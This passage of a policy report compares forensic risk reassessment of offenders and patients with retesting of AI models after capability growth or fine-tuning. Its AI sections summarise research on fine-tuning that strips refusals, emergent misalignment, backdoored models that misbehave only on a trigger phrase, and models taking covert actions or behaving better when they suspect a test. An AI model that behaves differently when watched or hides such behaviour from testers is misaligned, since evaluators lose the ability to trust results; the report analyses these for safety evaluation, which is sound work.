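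A better test uses one set of offences and varies how often the score is updated. For reoffending within 180 days of an ACUTE-2007 rating, the first score reached 0.678, updating it every 180 days gave 0.680, and using every new rating gave 0.708. For violent reoffending the figures were 0.634, 0.635 and 0.666. When factors change this quickly, updating every six months adds little, and the benefit comes from ratings about a month apart, the usual gap in British Columbia. The same comparison for the STABLE-2007 gave 0.693, 0.692 and 0.696, although the updated scores had a clearer advantage on a statistical measure of fit.

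Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the ACUTE-2007 at every meeting, or at least every 30 days, and the STABLE-2007 every six months instead of every twelve. The first recommendation has much stronger support than the second. Within the periods they studied, they found no point at which an old score stopped predicting. An improvement from 0.678 to 0.708 means ranking three more pairs correctly in every hundred. That matters to a probation service with thousands of cases, but an old rating is still far better than none. One of the researchers, R. Karl Hanson, helped create both tools, trains people to use them, and co-wrote the New Zealand parole study. The thesis on high-risk parolees is useful partly because it tested the same idea on a different group.

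Regularly updated ratings of changeable risk factors can predict violence on hospital wards well, even with little information about a patient's background. Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues, in *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital*, followed patients on forensic and general wards for six months and recorded these factors every one to four weeks. A model using only changeable factors had an AUC of 0.75, and adding background factors raised it only to 0.77. These figures do not compare newer ratings with older ones, so they do not show how often a ward should repeat the ratings.

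The evidence supports different intervals for different kinds of information in a patient's file. An interval of about a month suits factors such as access to victims, and six months is a reasonable limit for a full HCR-20 on a forensic ward.

### The shelf life of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation can go out of date because the developer builds a stronger model or because people learn to get more out of the model that was tested. Progress between models is easier to measure. METR tracks it using each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

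Estimates of how fast this horizon grows differ considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its measurements for recent models downward by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

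If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. The growth calculated for six months depends heavily on the estimate of D.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

With a doubling time of four months, a developer whose best model could handle one-hour tasks in January would expect its best model in July to handle tasks of nearly three hours. A January report on what the company's models can do would be badly out of date by then. The results for the January model could still be accurate, because the doubling time compares successive models, and an unchanged model improves much more slowly, if at all. This is a good reason to update a company-wide report often, but not to rerun every test on every old model.

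Whether growth of 2.8 times matters depends on how far below a dangerous level the last model was. If the threshold is m times the tested level, the company's best model will reach it after D × log₂(m) months, where D is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, a fourfold margin lasts eight months and a twofold margin lasts four. At METR's faster rate of 89 days, the fourfold margin lasts just under six months, so a developer that tests every six months would discover that it had crossed the threshold at about the time it happened. Developers should therefore retest sooner when a result is close to the threshold.

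This calculation is more precise than the measurements behind it. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's skills in programming and biology may not improve at the same rate. A threshold defined by how much a model helps a novice has no obvious equivalent in task length. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range.

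Doubling times, like the finding that most HCR-20 scores change within two months, show that the thing being measured changes, but not how much less accurately an old evaluation predicts what a model will later do. The parole studies measured the equivalent loss of accuracy for people.

A comparable study of AI would need dated evaluations of many models, repeat tests of the same models, and a record of later events such as confirmed misuse. Researchers could then check whether the repeat tests predicted those events better than the original tests did. This would be hard to do well because a developer has only a handful of major models, while a parole service supervises thousands of people. Safeguards would also make the results harder to interpret. If a test shows that a model could help make a weapon and the developer blocks such requests, no harm may follow even though the test was right.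 Forensic researchers have the same difficulty when ward staff respond to a high rating by watching the patient more closely.

A more practical study would measure changes in a model's test scores rather than catastrophic outcomes. A developer could record the best score its testers obtain at launch, then have skilled testers retest the unchanged model after three, six and twelve months. Any increase would come from better prompts, tools and tuning, so the results would give a direct estimate of how fast the original evaluation goes out of date. If the score hardly moved in a year, frequent retesting of unchanged models would waste effort.

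### The cost of waiting

Even with perfect evidence about change, someone has to weigh the cost of assessing too often against the harm of assessing too late. A simple inspection rule from maintenance planning combines the two. Let c be the cost of one reassessment and T the number of years between reassessments, so reassessment costs c/T a year. Suppose important changes occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes losses at a rate of k a year until the next reassessment reveals it.

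A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reassessments, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, T/2, and causes a loss of kT/2. With λ such changes a year, the total is approximately:

yearly cost = c/T + λkT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + λk/2, equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λk))

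Suppose, purely for illustration, that one reassessment counts as a loss of 1 unit and a year of unnoticed change as a loss of 20 units. If a change arrives every two and a half years on average (λ = 0.4), the best interval is √(2/8) = 0.5 years, or six months. If changes come four times as often (λ = 1.6), it is √(2/32) = 0.25 years, or three months.

| Interval | Yearly cost, λ = 0.4 | Yearly cost, λ = 1.6 |
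|---|---|---|
| Three months | 5 | 8 |
| Six months | 4 | 10 |
| Twelve months | 5 | 17 |

The rule is approximate because it assumes that every unnoticed change adds its own loss, even if an earlier one is still unnoticed. If a second change does no further harm, the best intervals become slightly longer, about 6.4 and 3.5 months. The rule also assumes that a reassessment reveals every change and that somebody acts on the findings at once.

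In the table, an interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total cost by only a quarter, so an approximate interval is good enough. Choosing five months when six would be best hardly matters, though choosing twelve when three would be best is a serious mistake.

Because of the square root, the interval should change proportionally less than the factors that determine it. Halving the interval makes sense only if the frequency of changes multiplied by the harm each one does quadruples. The federal Bureau of Prisons halves its interval in the last year of a sentence, which is easy to defend because an outdated score does much more harm just before release. If the doubling time for capabilities falls from seven months to four, and harmful changes become proportionally more frequent, a six-month interval should fall to about four and a half months.

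Assessments that take less effort should be repeated more often. An ACUTE-2007 takes roughly a fourteenth of the time of a STABLE-2007 interview, and for that reason alone its interval should be just over a quarter as long. The recommended intervals, 30 days and six months, differ by a factor of six. Faster change in the ACUTE-2007 items could account for the rest of the difference. Recalculating a PATTERN score takes almost no effort, so its interval under the formula should be close to the monthly one that the Bureau plans.

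The rule can also help a developer choose between frequent quick tests and occasional thorough ones, a trade-off Anthropic cited when it lengthened its interval. Suppose a quick test misses half of all changes, so some go unnoticed for several rounds. With λ = 0.4 and the other numbers as before, the best interval for the quick test falls from six months to about three and a half. A thorough test that misses nothing would be worth using even if it took up to three times the resources of the quick one, and at that limit a developer should run it about every ten months. A longer interval can therefore be right if the test is much better, but Anthropic published no estimate of how many changes its shorter tests missed.

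This calculation overstates the value of quick tests because it assumes that each round has an independent chance of catching what the last one missed. If testers repeat the same weak elicitation every three months, they'll probably miss the same ability each time. Running a quick test often and a thorough one at longer intervals would cover more of the risk than either alone.

For people, k has to include harm in both directions, because an outdated rating can leave a dangerous patient without enough supervision or keep a recovered patient locked up. A hospital that counts only violence will underestimate the loss and reassess improving patients too rarely. Good figures for k are scarce. van Os, Schoevers and Wiersma, in *Predictive validity of the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, recorded an incident in 13 percent of three-month periods and 21 percent of six-month periods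 among Dutch forensic outpatients. These figures show how often incidents occur between ratings, but the rule requires the number of incidents that a newer rating would have helped to prevent.

The best interval between assessments also depends on who bears the costs. If a developer bears the full cost of testing but only a quarter of the loss from a missed change, the best interval for the developer is twice as long as the best interval for everyone. A developer could arrive at the longer interval through an honest calculation, which is a strong argument against leaving the choice entirely to the developer.

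A constant rate λ suits patients better than AI models. Patients can relapse or recover in any week, whereas a model may stay the same for months and then gain several abilities in one update. A developer who based the testing interval on the average rate would test too often between updates and too late after one.

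## Reassessment after treatment and after further training

Hospitals and prisons run treatment programmes to make people less dangerous, and developers train finished models further to make them more useful. Both deliberately change the person or model that was last assessed, so the end of a programme or training run is an obvious event trigger for reassessment.

After a violence programme, the assessor checks whether it reduced the risk of violence, as intended. Developers usually train a model further for reasons other than safety, such as better code or a friendlier tone, so the tester has to check whether the training changed the model's safety unintentionally.

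### Scoring a person before and after treatment

Stephen Wong and Audrey Gordon designed the Violence Risk Scale (VRS) to measure both risk and progress in treatment. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Validation of the Violence Risk Scale for Australian male prison populations* (2025) lists six static items, such as age at first conviction, and twenty dynamic ones, such as emotional control and substance use. Each item is scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 78.

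A sexual-offence version, the VRS-SO, has 17 dynamic items. Kelley (2021), in *Use of the Violence Risk Scale*, explains how it measures change. Any dynamic item with a score of 2 or 3 counts as a treatment need. For each need, the assessor also judges how ready the person is to change, using five stages:

- precontemplation, in which he sees no problem
- contemplation, in which he sees it but has done nothing about it
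- preparation, in which he has begun to behave differently but often lapses
- action, in which the new behaviour is fairly steady
- maintenance, in which it has lasted and survived difficult situations

After treatment the assessor rates the stages of change again. Each step forward earns 0.5 points, except the step from precontemplation to contemplation, which earns nothing. This exception makes sense because a man who has only admitted to a problem has not yet changed what he does. A man who slips back loses credit. The assessor subtracts the total, called the change score, from the original dynamic score. The VRS works in the same way, as in this invented example.

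| Item | Score before | Stage before | Stage after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional control | 3 | Contemplation | Action | 1.0 |
| Substance use | 3 | Precontemplation | Contemplation | 0 |
| Impulsivity | 2 | Preparation | Maintenance | 1.0 |

The man's score on these items falls from 8 to 6. Progress can take at most 1.5 points off an item, so it lowers the original risk score but never removes it. Even someone who reaches the maintenance stage on an item scored 3 keeps half of those points.

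### Whether the change score predicts reoffending

Researchers should compare men who started with the same score but changed by different amounts, because a large change score is partly a sign of high starting risk. Men with higher starting scores have more needs and more room to improve. In *Raw VRS Output*, the statistical supplement to a large study of the scale, men at the lowest of five risk levels improved by 1.6 points on average, and men at the second-highest by 6.1.

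*Assessing Dynamic Violence Risk* (Olver, Mundt and colleagues, 2022) combined North American samples from prisons and forensic hospitals, five of which had ratings from before and after treatment. In those five samples, 472 people had at least five years of follow-up. Their average total score fell from 53.2 before treatment to 48.2 after it, and 37 percent of them reoffended violently within five years.

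Among people with the same starting score, each point of improvement was associated with about 8 percent lower odds of violent reoffending (odds ratio 0.922, 95 percent confidence interval 0.876 to 0.969). The result held when the researchers adjusted for differences between the five samples, which was important because the rate of violent reoffending ranged from 9 to 55 percent across them.

Olver and Mundt's team built a calculator from the results. The table shows the calculator's average estimates of violent reoffending within five years, by pre-treatment risk level and points of improvement.

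| Starting level (score) | No change | 2.5 points | 5 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–19.9) | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| II (20–34.9) | 9% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| III (35–49.9) | 25% | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| IV (50–59.9) | 46% | 41% | 36% | 29% |
| V (60–78) | 72% | 67% | 63% | 55% |

An improvement of nine points is about twice the usual amount, but a man at level V who improves that much is still more likely than not to reoffend violently. At level I, the same improvement makes almost no practical difference, so reassessment after treatment is most informative for people at medium and high risk.

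The formula behind the calculator also shows what the change score adds to a current rating. It is

log-odds = −4.423 + 0.078 × starting score − 0.082 × change

The two weights are almost equal in size, so losing a point through treatment lowers the estimated risk about as much as starting a point lower. A man who starts at 60 and improves to 55 has an estimated risk of 46 percent, compared with 47 percent for a man who starts at 55 and does not change. This fits the parole studies, in which the latest rating predicted best.

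Ratings made after treatment ranked people by risk only slightly better than the earlier ratings did. The AUC for violent reoffending within five years rose from 0.697 to 0.720, and the static items alone reached 0.701. Re-rating matters more for an individual's estimated risk, which can shift by ten percentage points or more, than for how a group is ranked.

The evidence on sexual offending comes mainly from one large group in Canadian federal prisons. *A multisite examination of sexual violence risk and therapeutic change* (Olver, Nicholaichuk and colleagues, 2014) followed 676 treated men for an average of 6.3 years. Improvements were small to moderate (0.22 to 0.62 standard deviations), and most of the links between change and reoffending held after the researchers controlled for the first score. *A Prospective Multisite Examination of Dynamic Sexual Violence Risk* (Olver, Nicholaichuk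 and colleagues, 2020) extended the follow-up to 10.2 years for 570 men. Each point of improvement was associated with a 6 to 12 percent lower rate of reoffending, depending on the outcome and the analysis. For a man who improved by four points, the rate would be roughly 23 to 41 percent lower. Because the second study updates the first, it is good evidence that the link lasts but not an independent replication.

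Lewis, Olver and Wong (2012), in *The Violence Risk Scale*, also found lower rates of violent reoffending among high-risk violent men who had improved more. They followed 150 men, many with psychopathic traits, for about five years after an intensive programme in Canada.

Forensic patients have been studied less. *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Violence Risk Among Discharged Forensic Patients* reports that change on both the VRS and the HCR-20 improved prediction among 82 people discharged from a maximum-security hospital. However, the patients from this hospital in the combined analysis improved by only about one point on average, which is a small change to base a general rule on.

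*Risk relevance of psychometric assessment and evaluator ratings of dynamic risk factors* had a less favourable result. It followed high-risk violent offenders for an average of three years and found that improvement on the VRS was associated with less general reoffending but not with less violence. Of the five samples in the combined analysis, this one had the largest average improvement, 7.6 points. The study had fewer than 140 men, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one found in the combined analysis. Even so, its result is a reason not to treat a large change score as proof that a particular programme has reduced violence.

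People who developed the scales helped conduct almost all of this research. The results also don't show that treatment caused the improvement, because the analyses compare treated people only with one another. Some of the men may have improved because they grew older or calmer. The cause matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund a programme, but less to an assessor, who needs to know the person's present risk.

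The percentages may not apply in other countries. The Australian Institute of Criminology compared the calculator's expected ranges with outcomes for 938 men over five years. At level II, where the expected range was 5 to 13.9 percent, 25.8 percent of the men committed another violent offence. That figure is based on only about 60 men, but rates at most of the other levels were also at or above the top of the expected range. The case for re-rating people after treatment is good, but assessors outside North America should treat the exact percentages with caution.

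### Finishing a programme and changing through it

Institutions are tempted to record whether someone finished a programme instead of how they changed, because completion is easy to record. PATTERN, for example, includes completed programmes among the 11 dynamic factors that GAO describes. Two prisoners who finish the same eligible course get the same credit, even if one of them never spoke during it.

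Giving credit for completed courses can still help predict reoffending, because finishing a long course may by itself indicate lower risk. It is also inexpensive, and a prisoner can check and contest it. But the credit depends on attendance, so a new PATTERN score after a course mostly reflects that the prisoner completed it.

Clinicians take a similar shortcut with men whom US courts have committed indefinitely to secure treatment centres after prison because they were judged likely to reoffend sexually. Kelley writes that some evaluators assume a man's risk has fallen once he completes the programme, and others deduct a fixed amount for completion. Kelley objects that men start with different needs and change by different amounts, so a fixed deduction is too generous to some and too harsh on others. The VRS-SO avoids this by crediting behaviour that staff have documented, whatever phase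 of the programme the man has reached.

Tying reassessment to the end of treatment is also a problem because, as Kelley notes, these men go on receiving treatment assignments until a court discharges them, even if their risk has already fallen far enough for discharge. An evaluator who waits for treatment to finish before finding that risk has fallen would therefore be reasoning in a circle. At the Wisconsin centre where Kelley works, the average stay before discharge was 10.5 years. A rule tied to completion might not trigger a reassessment in all that time, so these men depend on the periodic court reports that most such laws require.

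Men may also be reassessed without having finished treatment. In the Australian study, 941 men had a rating after treatment, but only 79 percent of those in programmes had completed the full course. Re-rating the rest was sensible, since a man who drops out may have improved or become worse, and staff need to know which.

Change scores have their own weaknesses. In the studies Kelley cites, agreement between raters (where 1 is perfect) ranges from 0.68 to 0.83 for the VRS-SO's change score, compared with 0.73 to 0.97 for scores before treatment. In the Canadian research, the staff who delivered the programmes also did the ratings, so they were in effect assessing their own work. In Kelley's survey evidence, about 36 percent of forensic evaluators thought that no available tool had enough research behind it to measure change through treatment.

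Like a certificate of attendance, a developer's announcement that a model "has undergone safety training" shows that the training took place, but not whether it worked or whether the next round of training will undo its effects.

### What further training does to a tested model

The same weights that produce a language model's code and poems also produce its refusals. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, adjusts these weights to reduce the model's error on new examples.

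A little calculus shows why a tested property can shift. Let S be the property, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and let L be the error on the new examples. One small training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces L fastest. The property then changes by approximately

ΔS ≈ −η (∇S · ∇L)

where ∇S and ∇L are the directions in which S and L rise fastest. Refusals stay as they were only if the two directions are unrelated. If more refusing would mean more error on the new task, each step makes the model refuse a little less. Developers can counter this by mixing examples of refusal into the training data, but ordinary fine-tuning on a customer's task contains nothing that protects them.

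Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, the share that the model carried out rose from about 2 percent to almost 90 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less severely. The models tested are now very old and providers have since added screening of customers' data, so these figures don't describe current services. Further training can still weaken refusals, however, because later models also keep their skills and their refusals in the same weights.

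Later work found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent.

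In the study's comparison groups, models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, and a reviewer who checked only the assistant's half of the training examples could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

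A follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reported the effect in several leading models, with rates as high as 50 percent. Very little training is enough to cause it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. They could produce the effect with the simplest possible kind of adapter (a small add-on to the model's weights).

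Emergent misalignment can also be reversed quickly. OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. This is encouraging for repair, but it also means that a test result applies only to the exact weights tested and may be wrong for a version trained an hour earlier or later.

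These experiments are a limited guide to ordinary practice. The researchers chose data that would cause trouble, and they mostly measured models' written answers to questions rather than their actions with real tools. The bad behaviour was also usually so blatant that almost any general test would have caught it. But the scope of the retest still matters, because a developer that fine-tuned a model on code and then retested only its coding would have missed the effect.

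Results about a model's capabilities hold up better after further training than results about its behaviour, at least when the testing was done well. As METR describes, developers often test dangerous capabilities on a version of the model with its refusals removed, and sometimes fine-tune it further to see what an attacker could make it do. If a customer later removes the refusals, the results of those tests mostly still apply, but earlier evidence that the model's safeguards work does not.

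### Which rules make further training a trigger

Several frameworks mention further training. The table is based on the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Rule | What makes a new assessment due |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller copy) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change such as opening the model to fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
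| Amazon | A coming major update that could meaningfully raise capability |
| Microsoft | Six months at most since the last check on gains from fine-tuning and tools |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk |

Google DeepMind's framework lists finishing a post-training run as an example of what may prompt capability tests, and the results determine whether a full risk assessment follows. This two-stage arrangement is sensible for a company that constantly updates its models. California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

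Most of the company rules are triggered by a gain in capability. The fine-tuning experiments produced models that were no more capable than before but considerably less safe, and a rule triggered only by new abilities would not require such a model to be reassessed. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions is broader, since it covers changes that leave an existing report on safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The EU Code is broader still, but the duty to update the report arises only once the developer notices the problem. Automatically testing refusals and general behaviour after every training run would close much of this gap with little effort.

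OpenAI's rule also covers customers who fine-tune a model through its service. The decision to allow fine-tuning triggers a single assessment, which has to cover everything customers might do. This is probably the only workable approach, since nobody could run a full assessment for each of thousands of customers. But it requires testers to imagine the worst customer rather than the typical one.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address who must assess a model after another company modifies and releases it. The modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion for identifying modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.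 If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the cutoff is instead a third of a standard threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

If the modified model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it might add to the existing documentation instead of writing its own. A company that makes a change this large to a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment. The original developer cannot use the rule to have its model treated as new, because the guidelines count its own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

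One third of the original training computation is a very high threshold for fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A company then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about the size of the insecure-code experiment. The fine-tuning uses 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original number. Because computation is roughly proportional to tokens for a given model, the company would need about 1.7 million times as much data to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet it.

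The figure is defensible because a much lower one would turn thousands of small firms into providers of general-purpose models, most of them for harmless changes, and the AI Act places separate duties on companies that build high-risk systems. The rule is also a simple and fairly predictable way to allocate legal duties. But it is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting, because the amount of computation used in a modification indicates very little about what the modification did. Forensic services would make a similar mistake if they reassessed only patients whose treatment had exceeded a certain number of hours.

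### Learning to present well

Treatment teaches people what assessors hope to see. A man who has spent a year in a violence programme knows the vocabulary of triggers and coping skills whether or not he uses the skills. Kelley points out that indefinite detention strengthens the motive to present well, because that is how people get released. She thinks it is reasonable to expect this of anyone in that position, not only of people with manipulative personalities.

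*Does Dynamic Risk Change Predict Recidivism?*, a thesis from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, found that most of the test scores of 164 people improved substantially during treatment, but that none of the improvements reliably predicted reoffending once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons. There was also some evidence that people gave more socially desirable answers by the end of treatment. Impression management is one plausible reason the improvements did not predict reoffending, though the sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The contrast with the VRS results favours ratings of observed behaviour over self-reports.

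Developers face a version of this problem with models trained to behave well. The most careful study of it so far is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. As a proxy for it, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such actions before doing a task.

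They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed considerably from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but a few serious cases remained.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, which made the improvement hard to interpret. When the researchers manipulated this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. They concluded that they could not rule out that test awareness caused part of the improvement. The training may have reduced covert actions everywhere, or some of the reduction may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

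The training probably changed o3's behaviour to some extent, beyond making it recognise more tests. If better recognition were the only effect, and recognition always prevented covert actions, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97 percent of the test situations for the rate of covert actions to fall from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Such a high recognition rate seems unlikely. Counting mentions of testing in the written reasoning cannot settle the matter, however, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

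The insecure-code research included an extreme version of this, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. These models often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed them.

Forensic assessors reduce the problem by relying on what staff have seen over months, particularly outside treatment sessions. This works reasonably well because it is hard to keep up an act on a ward day and night, and because a man who behaves well for two years in order to be released has at least shown that he can. The maintenance stage of the VRS depends on this kind of record. A long record of good behaviour does not give the same reassurance about a model, since the backdoored models would have behaved well for as long as the phrase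 did not appear. A model also doesn't need a motive like the patient's to behave differently when tested, because training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations can produce a model that behaves well mainly in those situations.

Reassessment of a treated patient or a further-trained model should use situations the subject has not rehearsed. Apollo and OpenAI did this by testing on scenarios very different from the training examples. A forensic assessor can ask what a patient did when another patient insulted him at breakfast, instead of asking him to describe his coping plan.

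### Keeping the earlier version

People and models differ in the baseline available for reassessment. After treatment, an assessor can't reassess a man as he was before it, and has only an earlier rating, which someone made on a different day and perhaps by somewhat different standards. Errors in both ratings affect the difference between them. But a developer can keep the old weights and test both versions of a model on the same day with the same methods.

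Suppose a model scores 30 percent on a hacking test in January, and a version with further training scores 45 percent in July. Testers' methods have also improved since January. If they retest the January version with the new methods and it scores 40 percent, further training accounts for only 5 of the 15 points gained, and better testing for the other 10. The retest also shows that the January assessment understated what the old version could do, which matters if customers still use it.

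The same method helps with test awareness. Testers can compare how often each version's reasoning mentions being tested, and can give both versions the same disguised tests. Because new copies of a model don't remember earlier attempts, as a patient remembers an interview, testers can also repeat a test thousands of times.

The old version of a model is an almost ideal control because it does not change while its successor is in training. Forensic researchers have to estimate what would have happened without treatment by comparing groups of people, ideally assigned to treatment at random. Even with a perfect trial, they could estimate only the average effect, not how a particular person would have turned out without treatment.

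These advantages depend on the developer keeping the old weights and giving testers access to them. A company that fine-tunes an openly released model already has both versions. One that fine-tunes through a developer's online service can compare them only while the developer still offers the original, and developers regularly retire old models.

If the new version does worse, the developer can also withdraw it and go back to the old one, whose assessment still applies. A hospital cannot do this when treatment has made a patient worse, and has to start from his current condition.

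## How large a change must be to require reassessment

Most patients' scores move a little between ratings, and AI developers update their models constantly, so nobody can carry out a full reassessment after every change. Under a magnitude trigger, the old assessment stands until a change exceeds a set size. Whoever writes the rule must decide what to measure, which earlier state to compare it with, and how large a difference to require. AI developers began with simple numerical thresholds and have since dropped most of them.

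### The compute multiples of 2023 and 2024

The first frontier safety frameworks tied new tests to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version released that December, called for them after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a sixfold threshold. The three companies had similar models and concerns, but their thresholds differed by up to a factor of three, which suggests that none of them had strong evidence for its number.

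Developers have to estimate effective compute from test scores because they can't measure it directly. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance that would come from training the baseline model with K times the computation. To estimate K, a developer can train a series of smaller models by the old method, plot their scores against the computation used, and extend the curve to find where the new model's score falls.

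Suppose scores on a coding test rise by 5 points with each doubling of computation. A new model that scores 10 points above the baseline then counts as two doublings, or a fourfold increase. But if the difference could be off by 2 points either way, the true multiple could be from 3.0 to 5.3, so the developer can't be sure whether the model has reached the limit. Anthropic described the choice of method as an open research question and warned that it might replace the measure.

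Converting the multiples into time makes them easier to compare with calendar intervals. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an m-fold increase takes

t = 12 × ln m / ln g months

Anthropic's current policy uses a hypothetical example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the overall increase is ninefold. If progress became twice as fast, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (nine times nine).

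| Limit | At ninefold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so the six-month limit in Anthropic's 2024 rule would normally have applied before the fourfold limit. The fourfold limit would have applied first only if growth exceeded sixteenfold a year or if a single training run produced a sudden jump, which can happen when a company trains a much larger model. Such jumps are the best argument for a magnitude trigger, since a calendar trigger works reasonably well for steady growth.

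The limit should also be smaller than the safety margin, as it was in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The policy's fourfold limit and sixfold margin left a factor of 1.5 for late tests, or a little over two months at ninefold annual growth. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the margin but kept the fourfold limit. A footnote preserved part of the earlier approach. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

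### From a fourfold increase to "significantly more capable"

By December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had replaced their multiples with general phrases about capability gains, without numbers. Anthropic kept its multiple until February 2026.

Until then, Anthropic's staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. The policy defined this by the fourfold and six-month limits, and staff checked the fourfold limit with automated tests in risky areas. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the responsible officer could order it. Once a model reached either limit, the company aimed to finish comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month.

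Version 3.0 replaced "notably more capable" with "significantly more capable" but did not define the new phrase. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of any public model that the company determined to be significantly more capable than the models in its most recent Risk Report. Version 3.1, in April, kept this test. Version 3.3, in May, changed the test for off-cycle updates, which are analyses published between the regular reports. Anthropic now compares a model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests) or anywhere else. Version 3.4 has the same test.

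| Version | Baseline for a public model | Size of change | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Last comprehensively assessed model | Fourfold, or six months of enhancements | Comprehensive tests |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (February and April 2026) | Models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Published discussion |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | All models with publicly analysed risks | "Significantly more capable" | Published analysis |

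Anthropic changed both the limit and the consequence of passing it. The old rule required tests, while the new one requires an analysis of how the model's abilities and behaviour affect earlier conclusions. Anthropic still tests its models before release, so the practical difference is smaller than it appears in the table, but the policy no longer specifies how much testing a given amount of change requires.

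The present wording is also imprecise about what counts as an earlier analysis. It lists risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research, joined by "or", so on a literal reading a model joins the baseline once the company has published an analysis of any one of these risks. A new model could then be much better at biology than every earlier model with a published biology analysis, yet not be significantly more capable than all the models in the baseline, because some of those may have been analysed only for other risks.

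Anthropic's test for models it uses only internally is based on risk instead of ability. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

### The judgement in practice

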